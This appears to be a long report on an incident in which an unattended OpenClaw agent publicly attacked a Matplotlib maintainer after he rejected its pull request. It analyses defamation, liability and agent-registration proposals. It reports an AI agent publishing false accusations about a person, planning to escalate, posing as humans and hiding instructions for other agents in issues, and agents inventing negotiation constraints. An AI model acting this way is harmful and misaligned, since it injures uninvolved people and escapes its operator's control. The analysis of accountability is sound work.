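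The drawback of requiring a deposit on pull requests is that most of them earn their authors nothing. A researcher who had found a real flaw could accept a deposit on a bug bounty report because a $500 reward was available. Someone fixing a charting library for free can at best get the $5 back, and even a small chance of losing it may put them off. That $5 is also worth more to a student in a poor country than to a company running agents. Projects that kept the money would have a financial reason to reject work, so forfeited deposits would be better sent elsewhere.

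### Closing or replacing pull requests

Some projects have decided that outside code is no longer worth the trouble. tldraw closed its repository to outside pull requests in early 2026. According to Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Ruiz of tldraw asked why he would want someone else to write the code if writing it was the easy part. Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts changes only from its maintainers. OpenAI accepts no outside code for Codex, saying its own developers can implement things easily with Codex.

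These projects closed for different reasons. A company with paid developers can replace the lost contributions more easily than a volunteer project can. Danjou compares GitHub's off switch to bolting a front door for lack of a better lock, but he concedes that nobody has a better answer yet. Lamb (2026) describes a less drastic approach in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*. He can revise AI-generated code himself, so he now mainly reviews work from people who use the software he maintains.

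Treude and Baltes found that projects most often reported responding by restricting access. They warn that newcomers may get less teaching and fewer chances to be noticed as a result. This effect will be difficult to measure because GitHub's data shows whether a project currently restricts pull requests, but not when the restriction began.

Other developers want to replace the pull request. Zed, which makes a code editor, built Delta, a tool for writing, reviewing and merging changes inside shared conversations with coding agents. By 16 September, 33 people had used it to make 570 changes to Delta's own code. Delta helps people who already have write access, but strangers still need another way to submit changes. Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor, and the company's founder explained that "we're not going to strand contributors to prove a point".

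Two proposals would let outsiders send instructions instead of code. Alejandro Revilla, founder of the payment software project jPOS, suggested that maintainers improve a contributor's prompt and then generate the code themselves. The developer Pedro Piñera suggested that a project's supporters pay for the computing. Treude and Baltes found no report of a project using either system.

A prompt is usually quicker to read than the code it produces, and the maintainers would control which model wrote the code and how they tested it. But an agent could send 30 prompts in a day as easily as 30 pull requests, and somebody would have to decide which were worth running. A prompt can also contain hidden instructions for the maintainer's own agent, as the issue that the AISI agent opened in myPhotos did.

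## Who is responsible for what an unattended agent does?

Platforms can limit how much agents send, but some harmful output will still get through, and someone will have to repair the damage. The actuary Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so nobody can sue one or collect damages from it. Four parties could share responsibility for the Matplotlib attack: the anonymous operator who ran MJ Rathbun, the company whose model wrote the text, the makers of OpenClaw, and GitHub, which hosted both the pull request and the blog.

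Blame and legal liability don't always go together. The law sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented. It also offers no remedy for some conduct that most people would condemn, which may include the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

### Was the attack defamation?

In the United States, someone who sues for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, that it damaged their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. Publication only means that at least one other person received the statement. MJ Rathbun put Shambaugh's name in the title of a public post and linked to it from the Matplotlib thread, so the post was clearly published and about him. It is much less clear that the post contained a false statement of fact.

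US defamation law protects opinions unless they imply false facts. Nobody can prove or disprove that Shambaugh was insecure or was guarding a "little fiefdom", and the charge of hypocrisy relied on performance changes he had actually submitted. The agent also presented invented details as facts, and calling the post an opinion would not protect those. But they would be defamatory only if they also harmed his reputation, and many false statements about a person do not.

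Shambaugh's blog calls the post defamatory, but in March he was more cautious, telling Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he didn't feel it was libelous. He thought the untrue parts did no serious damage and some of the damaging parts were technically true. For example, he had rejected a contributor because it was an AI, which would be bad if the contributor were a person. Shambaugh isn't a lawyer, but his view fits the legal test for defamation, and a claim in a US court would probably be weak.

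Proving fault would also be difficult. A plaintiff who is a private person usually has to show that the defendant was at least careless. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An operator who had not read the post could not have known it contained falsehoods, so a court would have to decide whether letting an agent publish posts that nobody reads first is careless, or even reckless.

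Canadian law is less favourable to the operator. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) discuss the Matplotlib incident in *When AI Speaks for Itself*. They explain that a claimant in Canada must show only that the words would lower their reputation, referred to them and reached someone else. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent, though the defendant can still rely on defences such as truth or fair comment. The three lawyers think a court could find that an operator helped to publish a defamatory post by giving the agent its role and objectives, or by leaving out safeguards. It is not publicly known which country the operator in the Matplotlib incident lives in.

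### Comparable court cases

Courts in several countries have ruled on false statements by AI. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot promised a discount that the airline later refused. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026), the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

Google lost a preliminary ruling in Germany over its AI-written search summaries. RIMPA's *German Court Rules Google Can Be Held Liable for AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) reports that a summary linked two publishers to scams, although the search results themselves contained no such claim. London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output* identifies the case as 26 O 869/26 of the Munich Regional Court.

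A Beijing court ruled against an individual user who had published an AI-generated video about a livestreaming company and then blamed the AI (MLex, *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case*, 2026). The court held that users must check the accuracy of what they publish, and it ordered a public apology.

OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement, according to Schjødt's *Artificial intelligence and defamation*. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains that the court relied on the fact that the journalist knew ChatGPT might make things up. Polity's *Who is to blame when AI defames* (2026) adds that Walters had to show actual malice because he was a public figure.

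Air Canada, Google and the Beijing defendant each presented the statement to the public themselves. OpenAI answered one person, who knew the answer might be wrong. None of these four cases involved an agent that published on its own initiative. MJ Rathbun's operator most resembles the Beijing defendant, because the blog belonged to the operator. But the Beijing defendant chose to publish the video, whereas the operator denies having seen the post before it went online.

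The financial harm can also be much greater than in Shambaugh's case, where he mainly lost time. The company LTL LED is seeking over $100 million from Google because an AI tool falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to Quinn Emanuel.

### What the operator knew and could have done

The operator followed the agent through its blog, which contained warnings. After the attack, the agent wrote in *Two Hours of War* (MJ Rathbun, 2026) that it planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", consider appealing to other Matplotlib maintainers, and document future incidents as part of a case for "AI contributor rights". The operator has not said whether they read these plans, but admits that the agent told them about the negative reactions.

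It is harder to say what the operator should have done before the attack. US courts sometimes assess negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm.

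Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack does $5,000 worth of harm to its target in time and distress, and that one in 100,000 rejected pull requests leads to an attack. The expected harm is then five cents per rejection. If reading what the agent writes after each rejection takes three minutes, worth $2, the operator need not do it under the formula. Adding an instruction never to write about named people also takes about three minutes, but the instruction covers every later rejection. At 20 rejections a month, it would prevent $12 of expected harm a year if the agent always obeyed it, and $6 if the agent obeyed it half the time. Once the operator knew about the attack, the harm was no longer a remote possibility, and deleting the post would have taken a minute.

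Shambaugh would still have trouble winning a negligence claim in the United States, where courts are more willing to compensate people for physical injury and property damage than for harm to their reputation alone. He would also need to know the operator's name.

The law of principal and agent could make the operator liable even if they were not careless. Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of the job. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can apply the same reasoning to AI agents, and that an agent with broad instructions has a broad job. MJ Rathbun's instructions were to respond to people on GitHub and to blog about its dealings with them, and the attack closely fits those instructions. The operator could reply that the attack served none of their purposes, but the agent was trying to get a pull request accepted, which was its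 assigned work.

American law has traditionally treated a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent in the legal sense. If a court took that view, Shambaugh would normally have to show that the operator had been careless. Even if a court treated the operator like an employer, employers are liable only when the employee has committed a legal wrong, so the claim would probably fail if the post was not defamatory.

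AB 316, a California law signed in October 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*). Defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. If the law applied to a claim over an unattended agent, the dispute would be about what the operator could have foreseen.

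GitHub's *Terms of Service* make a person responsible for what an automated account does. In the version that took effect on 27 April 2026, only a human may create an account, and a "machine account" for automated work must belong to someone who "is responsible for its actions", even if several people direct it. Users are also responsible for their content "and any harm resulting from it". An earlier version applied when the attack happened in February. The terms are a contract between GitHub and the account's owner, so they allow GitHub to act against the owner but probably don't give Shambaugh a right to sue.

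The operator's best excuse is that few people would have expected the attack. The soul file was fairly tame, and attacks of this kind were almost unheard of. Shambaugh told Weiss that the behaviour was consistent with how the models work but came as a surprise because the big AI companies had said so much about their safety testing. The excuse is reasonable for the night of the attack but much weaker for the following six days, because at some point the operator learned of the reaction and still left the agent running and the post online.

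### "I did not instruct it"

If the operator's denial is true, they did not mean to harm Shambaugh and deserve less blame than someone who did. But the denial does not show that they had no part in the harm. The statement Shambaugh published also quotes a typical message to the agent, "respond how you want". Someone who gives that instruction to an agent with a public blog lets it choose the response and bears some responsibility for the choice.

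One reader of Shambaugh's post compared the agent's operator to a person who pulls a trigger without looking. Another disagreed and thought the operator was more like someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it. The second comparison is fairer, because the operator chose neither the target nor the moment. It is still too harsh, because a program for fixing bugs isn't obviously dangerous the way a gun is.

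MJ Rathbun also defended its operator. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh reproduces, it argued that a boss who tells an employee not to do something again "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". Taken literally, this is backwards. Suppose two managers each have an employee who insults a customer. The first had told the staff to be polite, and the second said nothing until the customer complained. Most people would blame the second manager more.

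A manager who warns the staff about a problem deserves more blame than one who says nothing only if they then ignore signs that the warning isn't working. A more sensible version of the argument for blaming them more is that they have evidently foreseen the problem, while the silent manager may never have thought of it. But it is better to foresee a risk and try to prevent it than not to think about it.

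The agent also wrongly argued that an operator can only add a note to the prompt, whereas an employer can retrain or dismiss a worker. An operator can switch the agent off at once, withdraw its access to GitHub, change the model or delete its posts. If notes in the prompt are unreliable, that is a reason to set firmer limits before the agent starts.

The law on animals may be a better comparison than the law on employees. Gervais and Nay point out that courts have long held animal owners responsible without treating the animal as a wrongdoer. Traditionally, owners of pets and farm animals are strictly liable for harm caused by a dangerous tendency they knew about. An owner who had no reason to expect a dog's first bite may escape strict liability for that bite but not for the second. By this standard, MJ Rathbun's operator would have been strictly liable for another attack once they knew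 about the one on Shambaugh.

### The company that provided the model

The company whose model wrote the attack has not been identified. It would have received the agent's instructions with the request, but probably no employee read them. It would also have seen only part of the agent's work, because the operator used several providers.

The argument for holding the provider responsible is that its model could have refused to write the post, whether or not the operator ordered it. One change to a model also affects every agent that uses it. Shambaugh told Weiss that AI companies make safety promises they can't necessarily keep. He thought their testing might work for questions such as how to build a nuclear weapon, but not necessarily for cases like his.

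Deciding what a model should refuse is difficult. Someone whose work was rejected for a discriminatory reason could fairly complain in public and name the maintainer responsible, and Shambaugh himself wants people to be able to do this. A model that refused to help with any public complaint about a named person would also fail journalists and dissatisfied customers. A narrower rule would be easier to defend: a model working as an unattended agent should not publish accusations against a private individual until a person has approved them. The model would often have enough information to apply this rule, because an agent's instructions usually describe its role.

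In a US court, the provider could cite OpenAI's victory over Walters, but the journalist in that case knew he was reading ChatGPT's answer. A visitor to MJ Rathbun's blog had not agreed to any chatbot's terms and may not have seen a warning about mistakes. The provider's better defence is that it sent text to the operator's software and published nothing itself.

A claimant might cite a California hiring case. Li reports that in July 2024 a federal court allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants, on the basis that both Workday and an employer could be directly liable. But that software did a specific job for the employer, while a general-purpose language model is further removed from any particular use.

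European law is no clearer about a case like this. The EU's AI Act requires the companies that provide some general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, notes that several parties may be responsible for a customised OpenClaw agent. If the operator used an open model on their own computer, no provider could have stopped the request.

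### The makers of OpenClaw

OpenClaw's developers probably knew nothing about MJ Rathbun, but they built the features that let it work alone, including the timer and the soul file that an agent can rewrite. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) argues that how far a system behaves like an intentional actor depends on its designers' choices. By that argument, developers who let an agent pursue goals for days and edit its own rules share responsibility for what it does.

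They could also have prevented harm with little effort. In the earlier invented example, 50,000 unattended agents together attacked ten maintainers a month, which at $5,000 per attack is $50,000 of harm. A line in the default soul file telling agents not to write about named people would take a few minutes to write and, if obeyed half the time, would prevent $25,000 of that harm each month. A reader of Shambaugh's fourth post thought the main flaw was that all the agent's safety rules were in the soul file, with no limits enforced outside it. Another described a design that would have held the attack as a draft until the operator approved it. Both were promoting their own software, but the agent at least couldn't remove a limit outside the soul file by editing that file.

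The main argument for the developers is that OpenClaw is free software that anyone can modify, so an operator could have deleted an extra rule. The developers also had little time to learn from experience. Li writes that the program became popular in late January, when it gained 80,000 stars on GitHub within days. The attack came about two weeks later. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, has since announced a move to OpenAI and handed the project to a foundation.

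Holding these developers liable could also hurt the people it was meant to protect. If developers of free software had to pay for whatever strangers did with it, Matplotlib's volunteers would face the same risk. A rule limited to foreseeable harm from unsafe default settings would be easier to justify.

US courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, which mostly kept it outside strict product liability. Gervais and Nay see a change in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old's use of a chatbot. In 2025 a Florida federal court let several claims about the product's design go ahead, although Lee and colleagues stress that it did not decide whether those claims were right. Character Technologies offered consumers a finished service, whereas OpenClaw's developers gave away code that others had to install, connect to a model and supply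 with accounts.

### GitHub as the host

GitHub is the best protected of the four under US law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material someone else provided. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that courts distinguish between hosting other people's content, which the law protects, and contributing materially to its creation. GitHub hosted MJ Rathbun's posts but did not write them.

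Section 230 covers material from any person or entity responsible for creating it "in whole or in part". An operator who set up the agent and told it to blog would probably meet that definition, even if the agent wrote the attack on its own.

In Anderson v. TikTok, which Gervais and Nay discuss, a US appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover a platform's recommendations because they were the platform's own expression. This could matter if GitHub's software had recommended the attack to users, but hosting a blog that people reach through a link is different.

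To stop the post beforehand, GitHub would have had to check everything its users publish. It could have removed the post later, since its terms allow it to take down content that breaks the law or its policies. In the European Union, hosts can lose their legal protection if they know about illegal content and fail to act quickly. In the United States, Section 230 has no such condition for defamation. Shambaugh may not have wanted the post removed, because he asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. GitHub's share of the responsibility is small before it receives a complaint, and afterwards depends on how it responds.

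### The "phantom agent"

In their May 2026 white paper, Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Nay, a fellow at Stanford, argue that a defendant should not be able to escape responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy. They call such a system a phantom agent because its actions have legal effects, but the law doesn't recognise it as someone who can be responsible.

Gervais and Nay start from how courts judge human intent. A court can't look inside a person's mind, so it infers intent from behaviour. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether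 the system has a mind.

Responsibility for an AI agent's behaviour involves three separate issues. Status is whether the agent is a legal person, attribution is who the law treats as having acted, and governance is how society prevents harm or pays for it. A court can attribute the agent's behaviour to a person or company without giving the agent any rights or duties. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI partly because it could shift blame away from people who still have control.

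The paper proposes five factors for deciding when to treat a system's behaviour as intentional. It does not apply them to MJ Rathbun, but the published facts allow a rough attempt.

| Factor | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: the gap between the instructions and what the system did | Large, if the operator's account is true |
| Persistence: whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles | Strong; it planned further steps and kept opening pull requests |
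| Reliance: whether its design encouraged people to trust it | Weak; its website identified it as an agent |
| Opacity: how hard it is to reconstruct what happened | High; the operator has not published the session records |
| Context: whether the setting was high-risk or the users vulnerable | Lower risk than medicine, finance or services for children |

On these facts, a court that used the factors would have some reason to treat the attack as intentional. It would then have to attribute the attack to somebody. Gervais and Nay argue that people who give an agent more discretion should bear more of the risk, so the operator's lack of involvement would count against them. Gervais and Nay would also let courts draw unfavourable conclusions about defendants who controlled a system but can't explain what it did, which would leave an operator without logs worse off than one who had kept them.

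Lee and colleagues point out that the five factors are not an established legal test. The factors also don't determine how to divide responsibility. Gervais and Nay assign responsibility according to what developers, deployers and users each control, but provide no method for comparing their shares.

The paper's two experiments are also limited evidence. In 50 trials, agents kept their original goal through a series of failures. In 100 simulated negotiations, AI negotiators used tactics nobody had given them, such as inventing budget limits. Claude Code built and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that controlled tests don't represent every system.

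They use the results mainly to argue that, as evidence of such behaviour accumulates, operators will find it harder to say that an agent surprised them. A court may treat someone who deliberately avoided finding out as if they had known. The same applies to the attack on Shambaugh, which since February 2026 has given anyone who lets an agent blog without supervision a widely reported example of what can happen.

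If responsibility depends on knowledge and control, the operator should bear most of it for this attack. The operator decided what the agent could do, received its reports, and could stop it at any time. OpenClaw's developers and the model's provider knew less about this agent, but they could prevent many similar attacks at once. Their share of the responsibility grows as the risk becomes better known.

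### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The argument is that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. Nobody can predict in detail how an autonomous system will behave, and the system can't bear responsibility itself, so nobody may be responsible for some of the harm it causes. HIIG applies this idea to the Matplotlib case, where the operator did not write the post, the model's provider had probably never heard of Shambaugh, and OpenClaw's developers were not involved in the dispute.

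One reply is that the operator is responsible for choosing not to supervise the agent. The operator could not predict what the agent would write, but did control whether it ran, whether it could publish, and whether a person read its posts first. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but people still blame them for driving when they were too tired.

This reply shows that the operator bears some responsibility, but not how much. People leave dishwashers and spam filters unsupervised without doing anything wrong, and the purpose of an agent is to save its operator's attention. Leaving an agent unattended is wrong only if the risk was unreasonable given what the operator could have known. An early user who set careful limits and had no warning might deserve very little blame, even if the agent did serious harm. Several parties might also each make a small, excusable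 mistake, so that no one deserves blame in proportion to the damage.

However, compensation does not always require blame. HIIG distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful statements, and thinks the latter may fit cases like this one better. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or shared compensation funds. Li warns that such risks are hard to price because it is often difficult to reconstruct what an agent did and why.

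Money would help someone who had lost a job or a contract more than it would help Shambaugh, who told Weiss that the attack did not bother him personally. He was concerned about its wider effects and about other people reading it and getting the wrong idea. For that kind of harm, a quick correction by the operator would be more useful than a payment years later.

### Risks that maintainers never accepted

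Operators may accept an agent's risks to themselves. Li mentions that OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The loss was serious, but it was her own inbox. Running MJ Rathbun in a virtual machine with separate accounts reduced this kind of risk for its operator, but did not protect the maintainers the agent contacted.

A person who knowingly accepts a risk may lose the legal right to claim compensation if things go wrong, but they can't give up somebody else's right. Similarly, open-source licences usually state that the software comes without a warranty, but that disclaimer applies to the people who use the software under the licence, not to strangers their agents contact.

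Maintainers who work in public accept that some of the contributions and criticism they invite will be unpleasant, but they can decide what kind of contribution to invite. Matplotlib required a person who understood the change being submitted, so it had not agreed to deal with an unattended agent, let alone one that might publish accusations about its volunteers.

The operator called the project a social experiment, and the maintainers were among its subjects. Researchers who experiment on people normally have to explain the study and let them refuse. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, but maintainers had to visit the site to find out, and by then the pull request had already taken some of their time. Even if good code had benefited Matplotlib's users, the operator would still have decided for the maintainers that the benefit was worth the risk.

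An operator could instead ask a project's maintainers before sending an agent, or choose projects whose policies allow agents to work alone. This would take a few minutes per project, and many maintainers would probably say no.

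## How could an agent be traced to the person who runs it?

A maintainer can't sue or even complain to an operator they can't find. When the agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, he knew its account name and blog address. The operator came forward anonymously six days later.

The courts offer a slow way to identify the person running an agent. In the United States, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a judge to order GitHub to hand over its records of the account. These would probably include an email address and the internet addresses the agent had connected from. If the agent ran on a rented server, those addresses would lead to the hosting company, and Shambaugh would need a second order to learn who had rented it. Many US courts also require evidence that a claim is sound before they will identify an anonymous defendant, and his defamation claim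 was probably weak.

Several proposals would instead have operators identify themselves before their agents do anything.

### Thin and thick identification

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties each of an agent's actions to a person or company, and the paper compares it to the know-your-customer rules that make banks check who their customers are. Thick identification settles which AI system counts as the actor by sorting the models, copies and sub-agents involved into separate units, each with goals that stay the same over time.

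A story set in 2030 illustrates the difficulty. Someone accepts a phone app's offer to speed up their home internet. A Claude agent copies itself seventeen times, consults another company's model and works with a group of small open models that examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs record one particular build of Claude, which nobody claims to have run, and the small models no longer exist.

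For thin identification, investigators would have to find the person who sent the agent that approved the connection. For thick identification, they would also have to decide whether the eighteen Claudes are one actor or eighteen, and whether the other models belong with them.

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both kinds, because even a careful operator can't predict or watch everything an agent does. When a shop worker commits murder, the law punishes the worker, not just the employer. Arbel and colleagues expect capable agents to avoid penalties that get in the way of their goals, whether or not the agents are conscious. But a penalty works only if it reaches the system that made the decision. In one of their examples, Anna takes the blame for everything her identical twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to behave.

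It is hard to decide what to penalise when an agent can be copied and run on different models, as MJ Rathbun could. Its soul file and memory were text files, so the operator could have copied them to ten computers and had ten agents with the same memories and instructions. The operator also switched between several companies' models, so one model may have written the pull request and another the post attacking Shambaugh. The agent that attacked him could be the model that wrote the post, the files that gave it a character, or the combination of the two that ran that night.

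To solve both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could act only by presenting a digital certificate, and the law would require identifiable owners, which would provide thin identification. For thick identification, they rely on incentives. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power its AI managers need, so the managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. This is a prediction about how future AI systems would behave under competition, and these incentives would have little effect on a hobbyist's agent that owns nothing.

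A maintainer needs thin identification, which links an agent to the person who runs it. That operator can correct a false post, switch off the agent and pay compensation if a court orders it. Penalising the agent would achieve little, because its operator could start another from the same files that day. Even a maintainer who only wants to block a nuisance gains more from knowing which accounts share an operator than from knowing which share a model.

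### From registration to disclosure

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed an early agent identifier. It combines a unique string for one running copy of an AI system with information about that copy, such as earlier incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the plane's maintenance history. In August 2026, a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies designed a scheme that focuses more on identifying the operator. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe it in the online publication AI Frontiers.

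Under this scheme, an operator would first register the agent with an independent registry, which would record who is responsible for it. The registry would issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a car's number plate, this identifier would mean little to a stranger, but the registry could trace it to the operator. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same user, so two sites can't easily combine their records. The registry would also store a profile of the agent, including its models and permissions.

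The agent then has to prove that the identifier belongs to it, usually with a digital signature. The agent's software holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and the operator publishes a matching public key. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from each request it sends, such as a request to open a pull request. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the request. The check fails if the signature was made without the private key or if even one signed character has changed.

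GitHub would run this check when the request arrived. Signatures prevent someone from altering an identifier in transit or forging one in another person's name, two of the attacks that Chan and colleagues consider. They don't prevent an operator from lending a key to somebody else's agent, or a thief from stealing it.

GitHub could then ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask the registry for parts of the profile. A neutral third party could hold the operator's name and release it only through due process of law, after the agent had caused harm. The records would have to be kept after the agent is switched off, since a court case can begin long afterward. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could begin with existing and proposed technical standards, without a new law or government body.

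### What Web Bot Auth can prove

A draft protocol called Web Bot Auth already covers the signing step. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how automated programs can sign their web requests so that websites can verify who sent them. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their draft of 1 September belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, but is not yet a standard.

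Meunier (2025) explained on an IETF mailing list that a bot's owner publishes its public keys at a standard web address, and each request includes a line giving their location. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a machine-readable card with the bot's identity, purpose and expected number of requests.

Without signatures, a bot identifies itself only by name, and any program can call itself Googlebot. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) compares an unsigned bot to a person in a costume shouting that they are a police officer, and a signature to a badge that others can verify. It reported in January that OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard were already using such signatures for agent traffic.

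But she also notes that Web Bot Auth identifies the company that operates a bot, not the customer who gave it a task. It suits an agent that runs on OpenAI's own servers. OpenClaw sends its requests to GitHub from a machine the operator controls, so the model provider can't sign them. The operator could, but this would prove only that the same key signed every request. GitHub already knows which account is acting, because the agent has to log in, but a signature wouldn't identify the person behind the account unless somebody had registered the key under a real name.

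### A federal register of agents

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a register of agent providers at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He released a discussion draft of the bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in June. According to the Senate's record, he introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there.

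The bill is mainly about consumers who want an agent of their choice to shop or manage accounts for them. Large platforms would have to admit these agents on the same terms as human users, and the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC first. In the June draft, "provider" includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so it could include someone like MJ Rathbun's operator. Platforms could turn away agents whose providers had not registered.

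Providers could self-certify when they register, and the FTC or a certification body would have up to 180 days to evaluate each registration. The agent MJ Rathbun had been running for only about two weeks when its operator came forward, so a false name in a registration could have gone unnoticed throughout those two weeks.

The draft bill would also do little for a maintainer harmed by an agent. Most of an agent's duties are to its own user, whose data it must protect and whose directions it must follow. The agent must keep real-time records of its actions, but only its user has a right to see them, and the user can have them deleted. The registration rules include no procedure for telling a stranger who runs an agent. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill also does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

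The draft bill may not cover GitHub, because it applies only to consumer-facing services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. If it did, it might limit the tools GitHub could offer maintainers, because a switch that blocked every agent's pull requests could conflict with GitHub's duty to admit registered agents on fair terms. That duty would fall on GitHub rather than on projects, so Matplotlib could presumably still close an agent's pull request.

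The bill depends on some things that do not exist yet. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* gives the example of privacy and security protections for agents' dealings with platforms, and suggests that such gaps are probably why Warner began with a discussion draft.

### The Matplotlib case with an identifier

Suppose the workshop's scheme had existed in February 2026, GitHub had required agents to use it, and MJ Rathbun's operator had registered under their real name.

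| Moment | What people knew in fact | What they would have known |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Only the operator, as far as anyone knows, could connect the agent to a name | The registry would also have had the name |
| When the pull request arrived | Shambaugh read on the account's website that it was an OpenClaw agent | GitHub could have confirmed this and labelled the pull request, without learning the name |
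| After the attack, less than eight hours later | Shambaugh had an account name and a blog address | He would also have known that a registry could identify the operator |
| Six days later | The operator posted an unsigned statement | The registry could have confirmed who controlled the agent |
| After a successful legal request | Nobody has reported one | Shambaugh or the court would have received the name |

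With the label, a script could have closed the pull request under Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop rule before Shambaugh read it. The agent might still have attacked the project, but it would have had no maintainer's comment to respond to.

Shambaugh would have had to wait much longer for the name, and might never have received it. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would disclose it through due process when an agent has caused harm. If due process means showing a court that he has a good legal claim, he would face much the same obstacle as he does now. The registry would still save him the search through email and hosting companies, and would be more likely to have the right name.

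A quicker service, which the workshop's proposal does not include, would have helped him. The registry could forward a complaint to the operator without revealing either person's address, and suspend the agent's identifier if nobody replied within a day. Suspension would have kept MJ Rathbun off GitHub for most of the six days it kept running after the attack.

With the identifier, a court would know whom to order to produce the session transcript. It would still need the transcript to determine whether the operator had told the agent to carry out the attack, because the same signature would appear either way.

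Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account, and would let platforms skip them for other actions. Chan and colleagues also think identifiers are most justified where the stakes are high. A pull request that saves a few microseconds looks almost harmless, so GitHub might well have skipped the check. Publishing a blog post about a named person is riskier, but a platform can't easily tell such a post from release notes without reading it.

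### Operators who never register

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its files, and run it at home without registering it. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that identifiers for systems people run themselves needed more study.

GitHub can ask for an identifier when an agent tries to open a pull request, whichever model wrote the code, so it doesn't need to control the model. Similarly, someone can build a car in a garage without a number plate but needs one to drive it on the road. Chan and colleagues suggest letting systems without an identifier use a service but limiting how often they can act. For example, GitHub might allow an unregistered agent one open pull request at a time and a registered agent five.

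This reply assumes that GitHub can recognise an agent, but an operator can avoid the scheme by presenting the agent as a person. During the AISI test, the agent at myNetwork posed as two people. Arbel and colleagues expect operators to prefer agents that are hard to trace, since anyone who runs an agent risks liability. Careless and malicious operators would probably be the least willing to register.

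In the earlier invented example, 50,000 unattended agents together attack ten maintainers a month. If 80% of the agents were registered and the unregistered ones were five times as likely to attack, registered agents would account for only about four of the ten attacks. Most victims therefore couldn't use the registry to find out who ran the agent that attacked them, even though it covered most agents.

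A registration rule would at least make concealment easier to punish. Today, an operator who doesn't disclose that an account belongs to an agent may not be breaking any of the project's rules. If GitHub required registration, it could close the account for hiding the agent without having to decide whether a blog post was defamatory, though only after someone had discovered the agent. Srinivasan points to a similar pattern in lawsuits over automated browsing, where companies such as Amazon complain that a program's identity was concealed.

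The rule would also burden people who do nothing wrong. Srinivasan warns that a few identity providers could become a cartel that decides which agents may use the web. She wants simpler registration or exemptions for hobbyists and open-source developers. But MJ Rathbun's operator was apparently a private individual running an experiment, so a hobbyist exemption might well have covered them. Free registration that takes a few minutes would be better than an exemption.

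### Several model providers, one operator

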